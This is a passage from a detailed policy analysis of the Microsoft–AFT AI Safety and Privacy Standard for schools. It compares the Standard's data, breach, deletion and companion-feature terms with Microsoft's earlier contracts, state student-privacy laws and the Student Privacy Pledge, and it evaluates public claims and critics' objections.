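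Districts may also be able to commission their own audit under the Data Protection Addendum, Microsoft's standard privacy terms for organizations. In the April 2025 edition, Microsoft (2025) allows this if its existing reports cannot meet the customer's audit requirements under data-protection law. The customer and Microsoft must first agree on the scope, timing and fees. An independent, accredited firm conducts the audit, and the customer pays all costs, including Microsoft's staff time.

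The auditor is not allowed to see systems that are "not involved in providing" the customer's products. This could defeat an audit about training, because Microsoft might argue that the computers it uses to train new models are not involved in running a school's chatbot. Microsoft issued a new edition of the addendum in November 2026, so a district should check which edition applies to it and whether that edition still includes this limit.

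### Security tests and breach notices

Microsoft must commission a penetration test at least once a year. Under the Standard, a test every six months is strongly preferred for systems that serve children under 13. Microsoft has 30 days to fix critical and high-severity weaknesses and 90 days to fix medium ones, and it must send the Academy a summary within 30 days of each test. The tests could show that a thief can reach students' data, but they aren't designed to check what Microsoft itself does with the data.

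Microsoft has to update its trust page only once a quarter, so an incident might not appear there for three months.

Microsoft must notify the affected district within 72 hours of becoming aware of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach. The first notice can be incomplete if it makes clear what Microsoft is still investigating, but Microsoft must then send updates. Under the April 2025 addendum, Microsoft chooses how to send notices, including by email, and the district is responsible for keeping its contact details current, so a notice sent to a technology director who has left may still count as delivered. The district is also responsible for any notice that the law requires it to give families.

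The 72-hour rule covers fewer kinds of problems than the ten principles do. The Standard defines a data breach as accessing, disclosing, altering or destroying Covered Data without authorization. The rule clearly applies if hackers copy students' prompts. If Microsoft's own engineers use the prompts to train a model, a district could argue that their access was unauthorized because the agreement forbids that use. Microsoft could reply that the engineers had permission to open the files and that misusing them is not a data breach. A district can avoid this dispute by adding "or use in violation of this agreement" to the definition in its own contract.

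### How long the promises last

The agreement's two-year term ends in September 2028, but Microsoft can leave earlier with 60 days' written notice and doesn't have to give a reason.

The text states that revocation does not release Microsoft from terms already in a district's contract, but it has no similar provision for when the Standard expires or Microsoft withdraws. The terms should still bind Microsoft in those cases until the district's agreement ends, because they are part of a separate contract. The greater risk comes at renewal, when Microsoft could offer a new contract without them. A district can reduce this risk by asking for a clause that carries the protections into any renewal.

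Districts can sometimes leave early even if Microsoft has not broken the agreement. Microsoft must give them a way to get reasonable notice before a new subprocessor (a subcontractor that handles data) processes Covered Data. A district can object on privacy, security or compliance grounds and, if it is still not satisfied, cancel the affected product without a penalty, but it must cancel before the notice period ends. In May, Microsoft cut its standard notice for new AI subprocessors from six months to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). A district that relies on the standard period would have those 30 days to notice the change, object and decide whether to cancel.

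When the Standard ends, Microsoft must give a district at least 30 days to export its data free of charge before deleting it. Under the April 2025 addendum, Microsoft keeps the data available for 90 days after a subscription ends, then deletes it within another 90.

Two of Microsoft's duties continue after a contract ends, in addition to the permanent bans on training, selling and sharing. The duty to delete data when the district asks lasts for two years or until Microsoft no longer holds any, whichever is later. The duty to report data breaches has two different end dates.

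Under Principle 9, Microsoft must keep reporting breaches as long as it or a subprocessor holds the data or can access it. Under Principle 10, the duty ends after two years or when Microsoft no longer holds any data, whichever comes first. Sparks described the duty as permanent, which is close to Principle 9 but not to Principle 10.

The difference doesn't matter if Microsoft deletes everything within a few months. But suppose a district's contract ends on 30 June 2027 and Microsoft keeps some conversations until 2031 as evidence in a grooming case. If hackers steal them in 2030, Principle 9 requires Microsoft to tell the district, but under Principle 10 that duty ended in June 2029. The Standard's instruction to protect students when in doubt favours the longer period, and state breach-notification laws may require notice anyway. Districts should copy only Principle 9's wording into their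 contracts.

### If a district suspects training on students' prompts

Suppose a district adopts the terms in December 2026. On 11 January 2027, a student asks an educational product for help with a story set in a town she invented, with an odd name and a detailed history. In late May, the same product gives another student a reading passage about a town with that name and history. A teacher recognizes it and worries that Microsoft has trained a model on the first student's work.

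The district should first look for a simpler explanation than training. The product may have found the girl's story in a shared folder that the second student could open, or she may have posted it online. Staff can repeat the request from a test account with memory turned off and no access to her files, and ideally another district would try it too. If the town still appears, it becomes more likely that the model was trained on her story. If the town doesn't appear, that would be only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data.

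Meanwhile, the district should save both conversations and suspend any automatic deletion that would remove them. It should also ask Microsoft in writing to preserve its records. Microsoft has to keep its staff's data-access logs for only 180 days, so it could delete the logs from 11 January after 10 July.

The district can then ask Microsoft whether it used the prompts to develop or improve a model and, if so, which model and why. It should also ask the Academy for the latest signed statement about training. Microsoft may not regard training as a data breach, so the lack of a 72-hour notice doesn't mean that no training took place.

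If Microsoft replies that it used the story to improve a safety system, it must prove that this met every condition of the safety exception. It would find the imaginary town hard to explain on those grounds. If Microsoft denies using the story at all, the district will probably have to prove that it did. The district could request an audit, but might have to pay for one that excludes the training systems. A lawsuit would let it demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, but could easily cost more than the $240,000 or so that the district stood to win.

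Suppose an internal email then confirms the training. The district can seek an injunction immediately. To terminate under the 2018 form, it would normally give Microsoft 30 days to cure the breach, unless a cure within that time was impossible. Microsoft might stop the training, delete its copy of the story and say that this cured the breach. The district could reply that the story had already affected the model's weights, and that only retraining or withdrawing the model would undo that. The Standard does not specify what counts as a cure for prohibited training.

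The Academy and the AFT could begin their own procedure at the same time, and might achieve more than one district could. They could ask whether Microsoft had used other districts' prompts and threaten to revoke its participation. Microsoft would have a strong reason to settle before that happened. The student's parents would not be part of those negotiations, so they would have to ask the district to insist that Microsoft retrain the model or withdraw it.

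## How much of the pledge is new?

The ban on companion features and the controls on agentic features are new, and the ban on AI training goes well beyond Microsoft's earlier promises. The other data protections are mostly older. Microsoft's standard contract already ruled out advertising and promised notice of security breaches within 72 hours, and many states had similar laws. The announcement's claim that there were no "meaningful federal and state rules" is mostly fair if it refers to rules written for AI, but it leaves out state laws that protect student data regardless of what software collects it.

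### Microsoft's earlier terms

Before September 2026, Microsoft's main promises about schools' data were in the Data Protection Addendum and its Product Terms, which set the conditions for using its online services. Both apply to customers automatically, so a district could enforce them without opting in. Unlike the Standard, they also cover general products such as Word and Teams.

In the February 2025 edition of the addendum, Microsoft (2025) promised not to use customers' data for profiling, advertising or market research unless the customer instructed it to. It also promised to report security incidents within 72 hours. PPC Land reported that both commitments remained in the May 2026 edition. The Standard adds a duty to report breaches that Microsoft reasonably suspects but has not confirmed.

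The addendum's only explicit promise never to sell data is in a section on California's consumer privacy law, which generally does not apply to public schools. However, Microsoft had little room to sell customers' data, because it could disclose the data only as the customer directed, as the addendum described or as the law required.

The Standard's 180-day limit for deletion matches the total time the addendum already allowed after a subscription ended. The addendum also let customers delete data during a subscription but, unlike the Standard, set no deadline for Microsoft to finish the deletion.

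Some less prominent terms changed very little. Customers could already cancel a service without penalty if they objected to a new subprocessor, and Microsoft already promised to keep its privacy terms unchanged during a subscription. The addendum is more specific about AI subprocessors than the Standard, which requires only "reasonable" notice. The May 2026 edition gives customers 30 days' notice and lets them disable the new subprocessor until at least six months after the notice.

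The biggest change to the data rules is that the Standard bars Microsoft from training on Covered Data outside the safety exception, even if a district agrees to it. In its Product Terms, as they stood in August 2026, Microsoft promised that its generative AI services would not use customers' data to train "any generative AI foundation model", except on the customer's documented instructions. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for many different products. The promise did not cover smaller models, such as one that predicts which students will fail a course. The addendum also counts a customer's settings as instructions, which made the exception wider than it sounds.

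Principle 1 clearly bans Microsoft from comparing two versions of a quiz generator by running both on last term's student prompts. The Product Terms would not forbid this test, because it would not train a foundation model. Microsoft could also argue that the addendum permits the test, since it lets the company process data to improve a product's "efficacy, quality, and security" as part of providing that product.

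The Standard may also help schools that try previews, which are early versions of products, because the ten principles have no exception for them. Microsoft's addendum warns that previews may have weaker privacy and security measures, and several of the addendum's protections do not apply to them.

### State student-privacy laws

California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), passed in 2014, applies to companies that design and market online services for K-12 schools. These companies may not sell students' information, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles of students for purposes unrelated to school. They must also keep the information secure and delete it when a school asks.

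However, SOPIPA lets companies use students' information to maintain and improve their own services, so a company could argue that it may train its school chatbot on Californian students' essays. The Standard closes that gap for districts that adopt it.

New York's Education Law 2-d, also from 2014, is stricter on this point. Companies may not sell students' personal information or use it for commercial purposes, which the state's regulations define to include developing or improving products. On a plain reading, this already prohibits Microsoft from using New York students' identifiable essays to train a better chatbot. Companies must also tell the school about a breach within seven days.

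Education Law 2-d covers only personally identifiable information, so it probably does not prevent training on properly de-identified essays. It protects teachers' performance reviews but not their lesson plans or prompts. SOPIPA does not protect teachers' data at all. The Standard covers all of this data and also applies to colleges, which SOPIPA does not cover.

The table compares the Standard's main terms with Microsoft's earlier contract and the two state laws.

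| Term | Microsoft's earlier terms | California and New York student-privacy laws | What the Standard adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI training | Partly: foundation models only, unless the customer instructs otherwise | Partly: New York bars product improvement with identifiable student data; California largely allows it | Covers all AI models, testing and de-identified data |
| No sale | Yes, in effect | Yes, for student data | An explicit, permanent ban that includes teachers' data |
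| No advertising | Yes, unless the customer instructs otherwise | Yes, for student data; California's ban covers targeted advertising | Removes the exception for instructions |
| Deletion | Yes, within 180 days after a subscription ends | Partly: California requires it on a school's request; New York requires contracts to deal with it | A deadline for deletion during a subscription |
| Breach notice | Yes, within 72 hours | New York: within seven days; California: under a separate general law | Covers suspected breaches |
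| No companion features | No comparable promise | No | The whole ban |
| Controls on agentic features | No comparable promise | No | The right to disable them, and some off by default |

### Were there really no meaningful rules?

The announcement was wrong about student data in most of the country. More than 40 states have student-privacy laws that apply to education technology companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025). Many of these laws require a district to sign a data agreement before sharing education records with a company. A company whose chatbot collects a student's essay has much the same duties as the maker of an online gradebook.

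In the AFT and Microsoft's joint press release, Weingarten said that FERPA and the health-privacy law HIPAA "never envisioned the advent of AI". This is true, but legislators did not need to foresee chatbots to ban the sale of student data. New York's restriction on using student data to improve products applies to AI training, even though legislators presumably had simpler software in mind.

The claim to novelty is much stronger for the commitments on how AI treats students. Neither SOPIPA nor Education Law 2-d covers a chatbot that acts as a child's friend or an agent that submits her homework. California and New York had passed laws on companion chatbots by the end of 2025, but those mainly require safeguards, such as reminders that the user is talking to a machine and procedures for users who mention suicide. They do not ban companions from schools. The 2026 state laws on AI in education,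 such as Idaho's requirement that districts adopt policies, mostly place duties on schools and officials rather than on software companies.

A district may also want a contract even where a good law exists, because state officials mostly enforce student-privacy laws and a district cannot make an attorney general take up its complaint. But Microsoft's addendum was already a contract, so districts could enforce its promises on advertising and breach notices before the AFT was involved. The Standard gives districts more promises to enforce and gives the Academy and the AFT enforcement rights that no outside body had under the addendum.

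### The Student Privacy Pledge

Microsoft had also joined an earlier public effort of this kind, the Student Privacy Pledge. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, created it in 2014. According to Inside Privacy's *Microsoft and Other Leading K-12 School Service Providers Pledge*, the first 14 companies to sign included Microsoft but not Google or Apple. The commitments took effect on 1 January 2015.

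The pledge consisted of six "do's" and six "don'ts", EdWeek Market Brief's *Student-Privacy Pledge for Ed-Tech Providers Draws Praise, Criticism* reported. Its main terms, as Tech & Learning listed them, will look familiar to anyone who has read the Standard. Companies promised:

- not to sell student information or use it to target advertising at students' behaviour
- to use data only for authorized educational purposes
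- to limit how long they kept it
- to give parents access to their children's information and let them correct it
- to keep the data secure and be open about how they used it
- not to change their privacy policies without notice and choice

Even some of the language is old. The preamble to the Standard includes the sentence "Students are not products." In *Microsoft vows to protect student privacy at all costs*, Shanahan (2019) quoted Cameron Evans, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Education, as saying that "students are not products, and that their data must never be sold". Evans also called for a comprehensive student privacy bill. Microsoft's fact sheet describes the Standard's commitments as principles that the company "has long championed", and the record supports this, at least on selling data.

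The pledge was voluntary, but a company that signed it and then broke it could face action from the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general for deceiving the public. It gave districts no contractual rights. The White House endorsed the pledge in 2015, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements*. When the Forum retired the pledge, it reported that nearly 500 companies had signed.

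After a data breach at Illuminate Education, which sells student-tracking software, the Future of Privacy Forum removed the company from the list of Student Privacy Pledge signatories and referred it to the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California and New York. The forum explained in *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* that publicly claiming to comply with the pledge while failing to do so may be deceptive.

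The other case concerned the College Board, which runs the SAT. The forum put it "under review" over concerns that some of its partners were passing on students' information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The College Board's Student Privacy Pledge Status*, the College Board regained its full status after it changed its policies to ban colleges and other partners from doing this. The threat of public removal evidently can get a company to change, which is encouraging for the AFT, whose main sanction is also revocation. But in both cases the forum acted on problems that had already come to light, and it could do little about hidden ones.

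Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Ferrari (2021) argued in *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge* that both the original pledge and its 2020 revision gave schools and families "false assurance" because of their many loopholes. The revision had added a duty to design products with privacy in mind and covered more kinds of data. The Standard is open to a similar complaint because it excludes general-purpose products. A parent who hears that Microsoft will protect student data may well assume that this includes Word.

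The forum retired the pledge on 25 April 2025. Companies remain bound by it for data they collected while they were signatories, so Microsoft still has duties over some older student data. The forum explained that state laws had made many of the pledge's principles binding on every company and often went further. *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that John Verdi of the forum added that the pledge was not designed for the problems AI raises, and that it made more sense to build an approach to AI from scratch.

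The sponsor of the last big industry pledge ended it partly because states had passed so many rules. Less than a year and a half later, Microsoft and the AFT justified a new pledge by citing a lack of rules. Verdi's second reason makes these positions easier to reconcile, because it applies to the Standard's newer terms on AI, while the forum's first reason applies to the older terms on data.

### Amelia Vance's assessment

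The AFT calls the agreement "first-of-its-kind". Amelia Vance, a lawyer and president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, a nonprofit that helps educators protect student data, told Keierleber that it was far from the first industry-led effort.

The history of the Student Privacy Pledge supports Vance, although "industry-led" slightly understates the AFT's part in writing the Standard. The AFT has a narrower case that the Standard is new, because it sets rules for chatbots' behaviour and gives districts terms to add to their contracts, and the earlier pledge did neither.

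In July 2025, when companies promised to help schools with AI education, Vance told Education Week that she would prefer "fewer pledges and more proactive action". She wanted companies to state what they were going to do and the federal government to check that they did not make false promises about safety or effectiveness. The Standard largely meets the first request, because most of its commitments are specific, but it does nothing to provide federal oversight. The Academy and the AFT can enforce the agreement, though neither is a regulator, and Microsoft helps fund the Academy.

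### Standard district agreements

Many districts also had their own privacy agreements with software companies. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, which brings together schools, state agencies and companies, publishes a standard agreement so that districts don't each have to write their own. Under one agreement it has on file (Student Data Privacy Consortium, 2024), the district keeps exclusive ownership of student data, including any intellectual property rights in it. The company acts as a "school official" under FERPA and must respond to a request for a student's records within 45 days or the period state law sets.

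The consortium's 2020 national form already included a ban on targeted advertising and a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches. It gives the company 60 days to dispose of student data after a written request, a third of the time the Standard allows, so a district with that term is better off keeping it. Companies often negotiate changes to the form, so a district would have to check its signed copy to know which terms apply.

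The Standard is stricter than the national form about de-identified data. Under the national form, a company may use de-identified student data to research and develop its own educational products. Principle 1 of the Standard bans Microsoft from using such data to improve AI models, although it may still use telemetry to improve its products.

The opt-in process also has a precedent in the national form's optional "general offer", which a company can use to let other districts in the state accept the terms it has agreed with one district. A small district can then get the same terms as a large one by signing a short form. Microsoft has made a similar offer to the whole country but has not published a form to sign.

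### The AFT's 2024 guardrails

In 2024, before it approached Microsoft for a binding agreement, the AFT published its own principles in "Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools", which has nine core values. The guardrails were advice to educators and policymakers, and no company had to follow them. But Microsoft took part in the discussion from early on. Cass Matthews, an assistant general counsel at Microsoft, appeared in a session on guidance and guardrails at an event on AI in education, according to a 2024 AFT article.

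The Academy now uses the guardrails for teaching. Its chief operating officer, Vincent Pilato, said every session begins with the nine values, according to the UFT's *Harnessing AI to support educators*. One of those values concerns AI's environmental impact, which none of the Standard's ten principles covers. Campaigners for a moratorium also raised this issue.

### Regulators' findings in Austria and Germany

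Austria's data protection authority has twice ruled against Microsoft over Microsoft 365 Education, the school version of its office software. Both cases began in June 2024 with complaints from noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna.

The first was about a request to see the personal data that Microsoft and others held. On 9 October 2025 the authority ordered Microsoft, the school and the education ministry to comply with the request and required the deletion of data from tracking cookies, according to noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, a log of the case. Microsoft had argued that it was generally not the controller. It appealed on 11 November, and the log still listed the case as pending in January 2026.

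In the second ruling, dated 21 January 2026, the authority found that Microsoft had placed the cookies on a pupil's device without consent, noyb (2026) reported. According to noyb, Microsoft's documentation shows that these cookies analyse users' behaviour, collect browser data and are used for advertising. Neither the school nor the ministry said it had known about them, according to PPC Land's *Austrian regulator orders Microsoft to stop tracking school children* (2026).

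The authority gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using cookies that were not technically necessary. Microsoft told AFP it was reviewing the decision and maintained that the product met data-protection requirements. It is unclear whether Microsoft appealed this ruling too.

A German regulator reached a more favourable conclusion about Microsoft 365 in general. In November 2025, the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse found that organizations could use it in compliance with EU law, PPC Land reported. The finding followed three years of negotiations over seven deficiencies in Microsoft's earlier data agreements. One was too little warning of new subprocessors, which Microsoft had addressed partly by promising six months' notice. Six months after the finding, Microsoft cut the notice for AI subprocessors to 30 days.

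The Austrian rulings are a reason to check what a product does as well as its contract. Microsoft's addendum already barred the company from using customers' data for advertising when the authority ordered it to stop using the cookies. The rulings apply European law, and they do not show that Microsoft has broken a promise to any US district.

The Standard might not help a US district that found similar cookies. It excludes general products such as Word and Teams, which make up most of Microsoft 365 Education, so the district would probably have to rely on the addendum and its state's privacy law.

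## How did Microsoft and the union present the pledge to the public?

From September, Microsoft and the AFT presented the Standard as a way to protect students until lawmakers act. On 3 December, Randi Weingarten and Brad Smith argued in Time magazine that privacy rules should apply to AI in the classroom. Most of what Microsoft and the union told the public is accurate for districts that have added the terms to their contracts. But their claim that students can "never be tracked" is too strong, because a district can approve tracking in writing. The Standard also excludes general products such as Word and Teams, a limit missing from both the September press release and Microsoft's fact sheet.

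### The op-ed in Time

Under the headline "AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too", Weingarten and Smith argue that protecting students does not mean falling behind: "We can both lead in developing AI and lead in protecting students." But they warn that "the window of opportunity is closing".

"We" presumably means the United States, and the argument seems aimed at people who fear that safety rules would hold back American AI companies. Microsoft accepted the Standard's strict limits on school data and still sells AI to schools, which is modest evidence for the argument. But Microsoft gave up less than it might seem, because its ordinary terms already ruled out training foundation models on customers' data without their instructions. A company that relied on students' chats to improve its models would find it harder to accept such limits.

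Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft Elevate had told Keierleber the day before that the work was urgent because AI was moving faster than the trust it needs. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to hurry, since New York City and Los Angeles are both reviewing their AI restrictions this school year. If large districts decide to keep students away from AI permanently, better privacy terms may come too late to change that decision.

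Privacy "rules" could mean laws or contract terms, and Weingarten has asked for both. Sparks reported that at the September briefing she said she wanted the Standard to become "an industry standard", but that her union would "keep fighting" for federal and state law. In its 20 September column, *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), the AFT urged officials to act now to make safety as important as innovation.

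### The family guide

Microsoft published "Understanding AI for Schools" the day before the op-ed. THE Journal describes the guide as an effort to reassure parents and educators that AI won't undermine students' privacy, safety or independent learning. It covers how Microsoft's AI products for education work, what protections they have and how much control administrators have. In a blog post the same day, Spelhaug wrote that the Standard's protections "are not just principles: They are commitments schools can hold us to."

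Microsoft's main measure to support independent learning is the Copilot Chat setting that limits students to Study and Learn. In June, Microsoft had also announced "Student AI Guidelines", which let teachers define how students should use AI in their assignments. Both work only if someone at the school uses them, and neither stops a student from opening another chatbot on a phone.

Parents who read about the Standard's privacy commitments and the Copilot Chat controls together might reasonably assume that the commitments apply to all of Copilot Chat. The commitments probably cover only Study and Learn.

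Defaults are also hard for parents to guess, because they differ between products. Copilot Chat stays off for school students until an administrator enables it. But Microsoft (2025) told IT administrators that from 1 January 2026 it would enable Learning Zone, an app in which teachers build and run interactive lessons, by default for all its education customers. Administrators could opt out at any time.

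A national guide can list the settings that exist, but parents have to ask the district which ones their child's school has chosen. Useful questions include which products are turned on for the child's grade, whether students are limited to Study and Learn, how long the district keeps students' conversations, and whether it has added the Standard to its contract.

### What Principle 7 requires

Principle 7 required Microsoft to produce this kind of material within 90 days of signing, by 6 December.

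The National Academy for AI Instruction's text requires a plain-language guide that explains what each of the products' main features does, whether it is on by default and what administrators can control. Microsoft must also answer frequently asked questions about privacy, safety, security, responsible use and how the products work.

During the 90 days, Microsoft had to meet with the Academy to review the drafts and consider its feedback in good faith. The Academy could comment on the materials' level of detail, format and accessibility, but it had no veto. Microsoft must now send the finished materials to its US education customers, post them on a public website and offer webinars about them. It must also review and update them with the Academy every year.

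Under Principle 7, Microsoft's materials are general information, not warranties or service commitments, so districts and families have no right to rely on them. If Microsoft fails to produce the materials, only the Academy can complain, and it has to use the Standard's procedure for discussing and fixing breaches.

Some limit on the guide's legal force is understandable, because Microsoft's lawyers would probably make the guide unreadable if every sentence were a contractual promise. But the limit leaves families poorly protected against mistakes. If the guide describes a feature as off by default and a parent later finds that it was on all year, neither she nor the district could sue Microsoft for breaking a promise in the guide. She could complain to a regulator that the guide was deceptive. A district that had adopted the Standard might have a better claim under Principle 9, which bars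 Microsoft from activating features with new kinds of data collection unless the district gets notice and can manage the settings.

Principle 7 is titled "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families", but it contains no rule about consent. The Standard's parental consent rule is in Principle 2 and covers only children under 13, for whom the law already requires consent. The Standard gives the parents of a 14-year-old no right to refuse an AI product, although the title of Principle 7, which Microsoft repeats in its fact sheet, could suggest that it does.

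The press release also promised families information about "what data is collected". Principle 7 does not list this among the guide's required contents, though the guide's answers to common questions must address data privacy. Microsoft has a more specific duty to the district, to which it must disclose the categories of data it processes and how long it keeps them.

### Why the speakers wanted a binding agreement

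Weingarten presented the agreement as an alternative to protest. "We can get angrier and angrier, or we can act decisively," she said in the AFT's September press release. She called anything less than legally enforceable provisions "simply a wish list" and said the union had stepped in because nobody else, including the federal government, had done the work. For families, the promised family guide is close to a wish list by that standard.

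Smith was more concerned with public trust. He said the agreement had to "have teeth" so that people "can have confidence in the technology that their kids may use", Sparks reported. Principle 5 of the signed text opens with the same metaphor: "A privacy agreement without teeth is not a privacy agreement."

Weingarten can cite a binding text when members ask why their union works with technology companies that fund its training academy, and Smith can cite it when a school board asks why it should allow Microsoft's AI in its classrooms.

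They were asking schools to do slightly different things, however. In a May speech called "Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On", Weingarten had called for an enforceable privacy standard and for bans on screens from kindergarten through second grade, student-facing AI in elementary school, and social companion chatbots for anyone under 16. The Standard includes the privacy terms and bans companion features in Microsoft's educational products for users of any age. It has no rule on screen time, and it lets districts give AI to elementary school students.

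The AFT relies on school systems for the rest. In Grabien's transcribed news clip *Randi Weingarten on AI and Education*, Weingarten said she was mainly concerned about learning rather than cheating, and especially about "cognitive offloading", or letting a machine do one's thinking. That was why the union had called for no screens in the youngest grades.

In the press release, Weingarten said New York City was "adopting our framework". That is partly true, but the city's moratorium on student AI runs through eighth grade, while she had proposed a ban only for elementary school. Parents' groups had also been campaigning for a broader moratorium since 2025.

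Michael Mulgrew of the UFT said in the release that the agreement, which offered districts better terms for Microsoft's products, "starts to level the playing field" between schools and technology companies. But he did not see it as a reason to end the moratorium. He told Sparks that he still supported New York's restrictions, which kept many students from using those products, and that teachers trained in AI should examine the materials before the city considered lifting the restrictions.

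"Until those rules are on the books," Spelhaug told Keierleber in December, companies such as Microsoft need to build standards with unions and school systems. He said they had "a very special responsibility" to do so. This argument is stronger for the terms on companion and agentic features than for those on selling data and advertising, which many state laws already covered.

He also conceded part of the critics' case about learning, saying that AI can hinder students' progress if schools use it "in a casual way", without teachers overseeing it. But he thought it was valuable in many situations where it helped students explore their course material and put it in context. The Standard requires Microsoft to supply controls that could support this kind of use, but it leaves the teaching to schools.

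### The claim that students can never be tracked

In the press release, the AFT claimed that the agreement ensures "students can never be tracked". However, the signed text allows tracking of students' behaviour or location if a district approves it in writing, and in a few cases without the district's approval.

Most parents would take "never be tracked" to rule out software that records where their child is or what she does all day. The release may have meant only that Microsoft cannot follow students around the internet to sell advertising. The Standard does ban any advertising use of Covered Data, and a district cannot waive that ban by approving tracking.

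Microsoft's fact sheet is more accurate. It lists tracking among the features that "require limits and review", which at least implies that tracking can happen. But the word "review" leaves unclear who makes the decision. A parent might assume an independent expert does, when an administrator in her own district could approve the tracking.

Some features also track students in the everyday sense, though it isn't obvious that they need approval. Microsoft advertises Learning Zone as giving teachers "real-time visibility into student activity". The Standard does not define behavioural tracking, so it is unclear whether this counts. Microsoft could argue that a teacher needs the information to run a live lesson, and Principle 2 allows data that is strictly necessary for the product. Few parents would mind a teacher seeing that their son is stuck on a question, which she could also see by walking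 past his desk, but it would be odd to tell them that nobody is tracking his work.

An accurate claim would be that Microsoft generally may not track students unless their district agrees in writing. That is still a substantial protection, and wording it this way would let parents know to ask their district.

### Other claims and the signed text

The table compares some of the other public claims with the agreement.

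| Claim | Source | What the signed text provides |
|---|---|---|
| "tech companies cannot use student data to train AI" | AFT press release | In September it bound only Microsoft, and it has a safety exception |
| "AI cannot make decisions without human oversight" | AFT press release | Products must allow for human review or approval, but nobody has to review each decision |
| The agreement "hands parents and educators control" | AFT press release | Districts get the controls and the contractual rights |
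| "we'll extend this agreement to every school district" | Smith, in the press release | Every district can have the terms, but has to request them |
| Ten "contractually enforceable protections for schools" | Microsoft's fact sheet | Schools cannot enforce the promises of a family guide and an equity study |
| "commitments schools can hold us to" | Spelhaug's blog post | True once a district's own agreement includes them |

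Most of these are simplifications typical of press releases, and the AFT explains in the same release that districts can enforce the protections by adding them to their agreements. The claim about parents' control is harder to defend, because a parent cannot opt in for her child, choose the settings or enforce the contract.

The fact sheet also overstates the number of enforceable protections when it counts ten. Its entry for Principle 7 covers only the plain-language guides that families will receive, and schools cannot enforce the promise to provide them. A district that wants the guide could ask Microsoft to include it in the district's own contract, with a date for each update.

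In a few places, the publicity makes the Standard's protections sound narrower than they are. Parents who read that Microsoft will not use students' data "to train AI models" might not realize that the ban also covers testing and de-identified data. On its support page for the Study and Learn Agent, Microsoft promises only not to train the underlying AI models on users' content. A district that has adopted the Standard can hold the company to the broader ban.

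### What the publicity left out

The most important omission from both the press release and the fact sheet is that the Standard covers only generative AI made mainly for education. The fact sheet refers readers to the agreement for the complete terms, but few parents are likely to read the 31-page document, which gives this definition on page 2.

Neither document mentions that the agreement lasts two years, or that Microsoft can withdraw with 60 days' notice. In the fact sheet, Microsoft calls the bans on training and sale "permanent", but they are permanent only for data that the Standard already protects, not for data collected under a later contract without the terms. The main problem with Weingarten calling the agreement "iron-clad" is also that Microsoft doesn't have to keep offering the terms, though they may be firm while they are in a district's contract.

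Some of the news coverage was more careful than the publicity. *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (Merod, 2026) reported that the protections would be "available" to all districts, which correctly implies that a district has to take them up. ABC News called the rules "sweeping", which accurately describes the range of subjects they cover but not the range of products. THE Journal reported in December that Microsoft could not use student or educator data to train AI models, but did not mention the safety exception in Microsoft's own fact sheet.

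## What do critics say the pledge leaves out?

Critics mainly complain that the Standard leaves open whether AI helps students learn and how old they should be before they use it, which is a fair description of the text. In studies, some AI tools have raised children's test scores and others have lowered them. None of the 52 strongest studies in a recent Stanford review appears to have tested Microsoft's AI products for schools. Other critics object that Microsoft helps pay for the Academy, which is supposed to hold the company to its promises.

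### Kelly Clancy: "a giant nothingburger"

Clancy, the Brooklyn mother who campaigned for New York's moratorium, told Keierleber that the new standards were "a giant nothingburger". She said they did not adequately address parents' concerns about AI's effects on learning and well-being.

Clancy's criticism is too harsh on the data rules. The ban on training goes well beyond Microsoft's earlier contracts, and districts that adopt it can enforce it. Clancy has a better case on well-being. The Standard bans features that simulate friendship, but it requires Microsoft only to "evaluate" its measures for students in crisis, and nobody has to check whether students are growing attached to a chatbot.

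She is mostly right about learning, since none of the ten principles requires Microsoft to show that students learn anything from a product. The equity study comes closest, because its researchers control the questions and could choose to measure learning.

A contract about privacy and safety was never likely to settle how children learn. A company can't sensibly promise that a class will understand fractions in the way it can promise not to sell data. However, Microsoft could have promised to pay for independent trials of its products and let the researchers publish the results, much as it did for equity. Spelhaug told Keierleber that AI should never come "at the expense of a learning outcome", and trials would let districts check whether it does.

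### Josh Golin: should schools use AI at all?

In Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, executive director Josh Golin applauded the unions and praised the limits on data collection and the bans on training and advertising. But he said the agreement "elides the most important question of all", which is whether schools should use student-facing AI in the first place. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the agreement also sidestepped the question of age.

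The AFT has addressed the age question elsewhere. Weingarten proposed an elementary school ban in May, and the union also wants secondary students to use AI tools only under a teacher's supervision, according to *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026). The Standard could have kept educational products off for the youngest grades unless a district turned them on. That would have left the decision to districts, and age limits arguably belong in laws and district policies because few people would want a software company to decide when children are ready for its software.

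Golin also feared that schools would treat good privacy terms as a reason to use the product, and that policymakers would think they no longer needed to pass laws. The first fear is reasonable. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* promotes the agreement as giving parents and educators "greater confidence", and a busy school board could easily read that as a recommendation. Districts can judge a product's privacy terms separately from whether to use it, as New York City does. The second fear is weaker, because the AFT keeps asking for legislation.

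Golin also criticized the burden on schools, which have to adopt the contract and enforce it. He said they were "not in a position to do" this and that regulators should do it instead. The Academy and the AFT can take on some of the enforcement, but a small district would still struggle to investigate a company of Microsoft's size. Golin wants industry-wide rules that attorneys general can enforce. He also wants a private right of action, which the Standard does not give parents, so that people can sue companies themselves.

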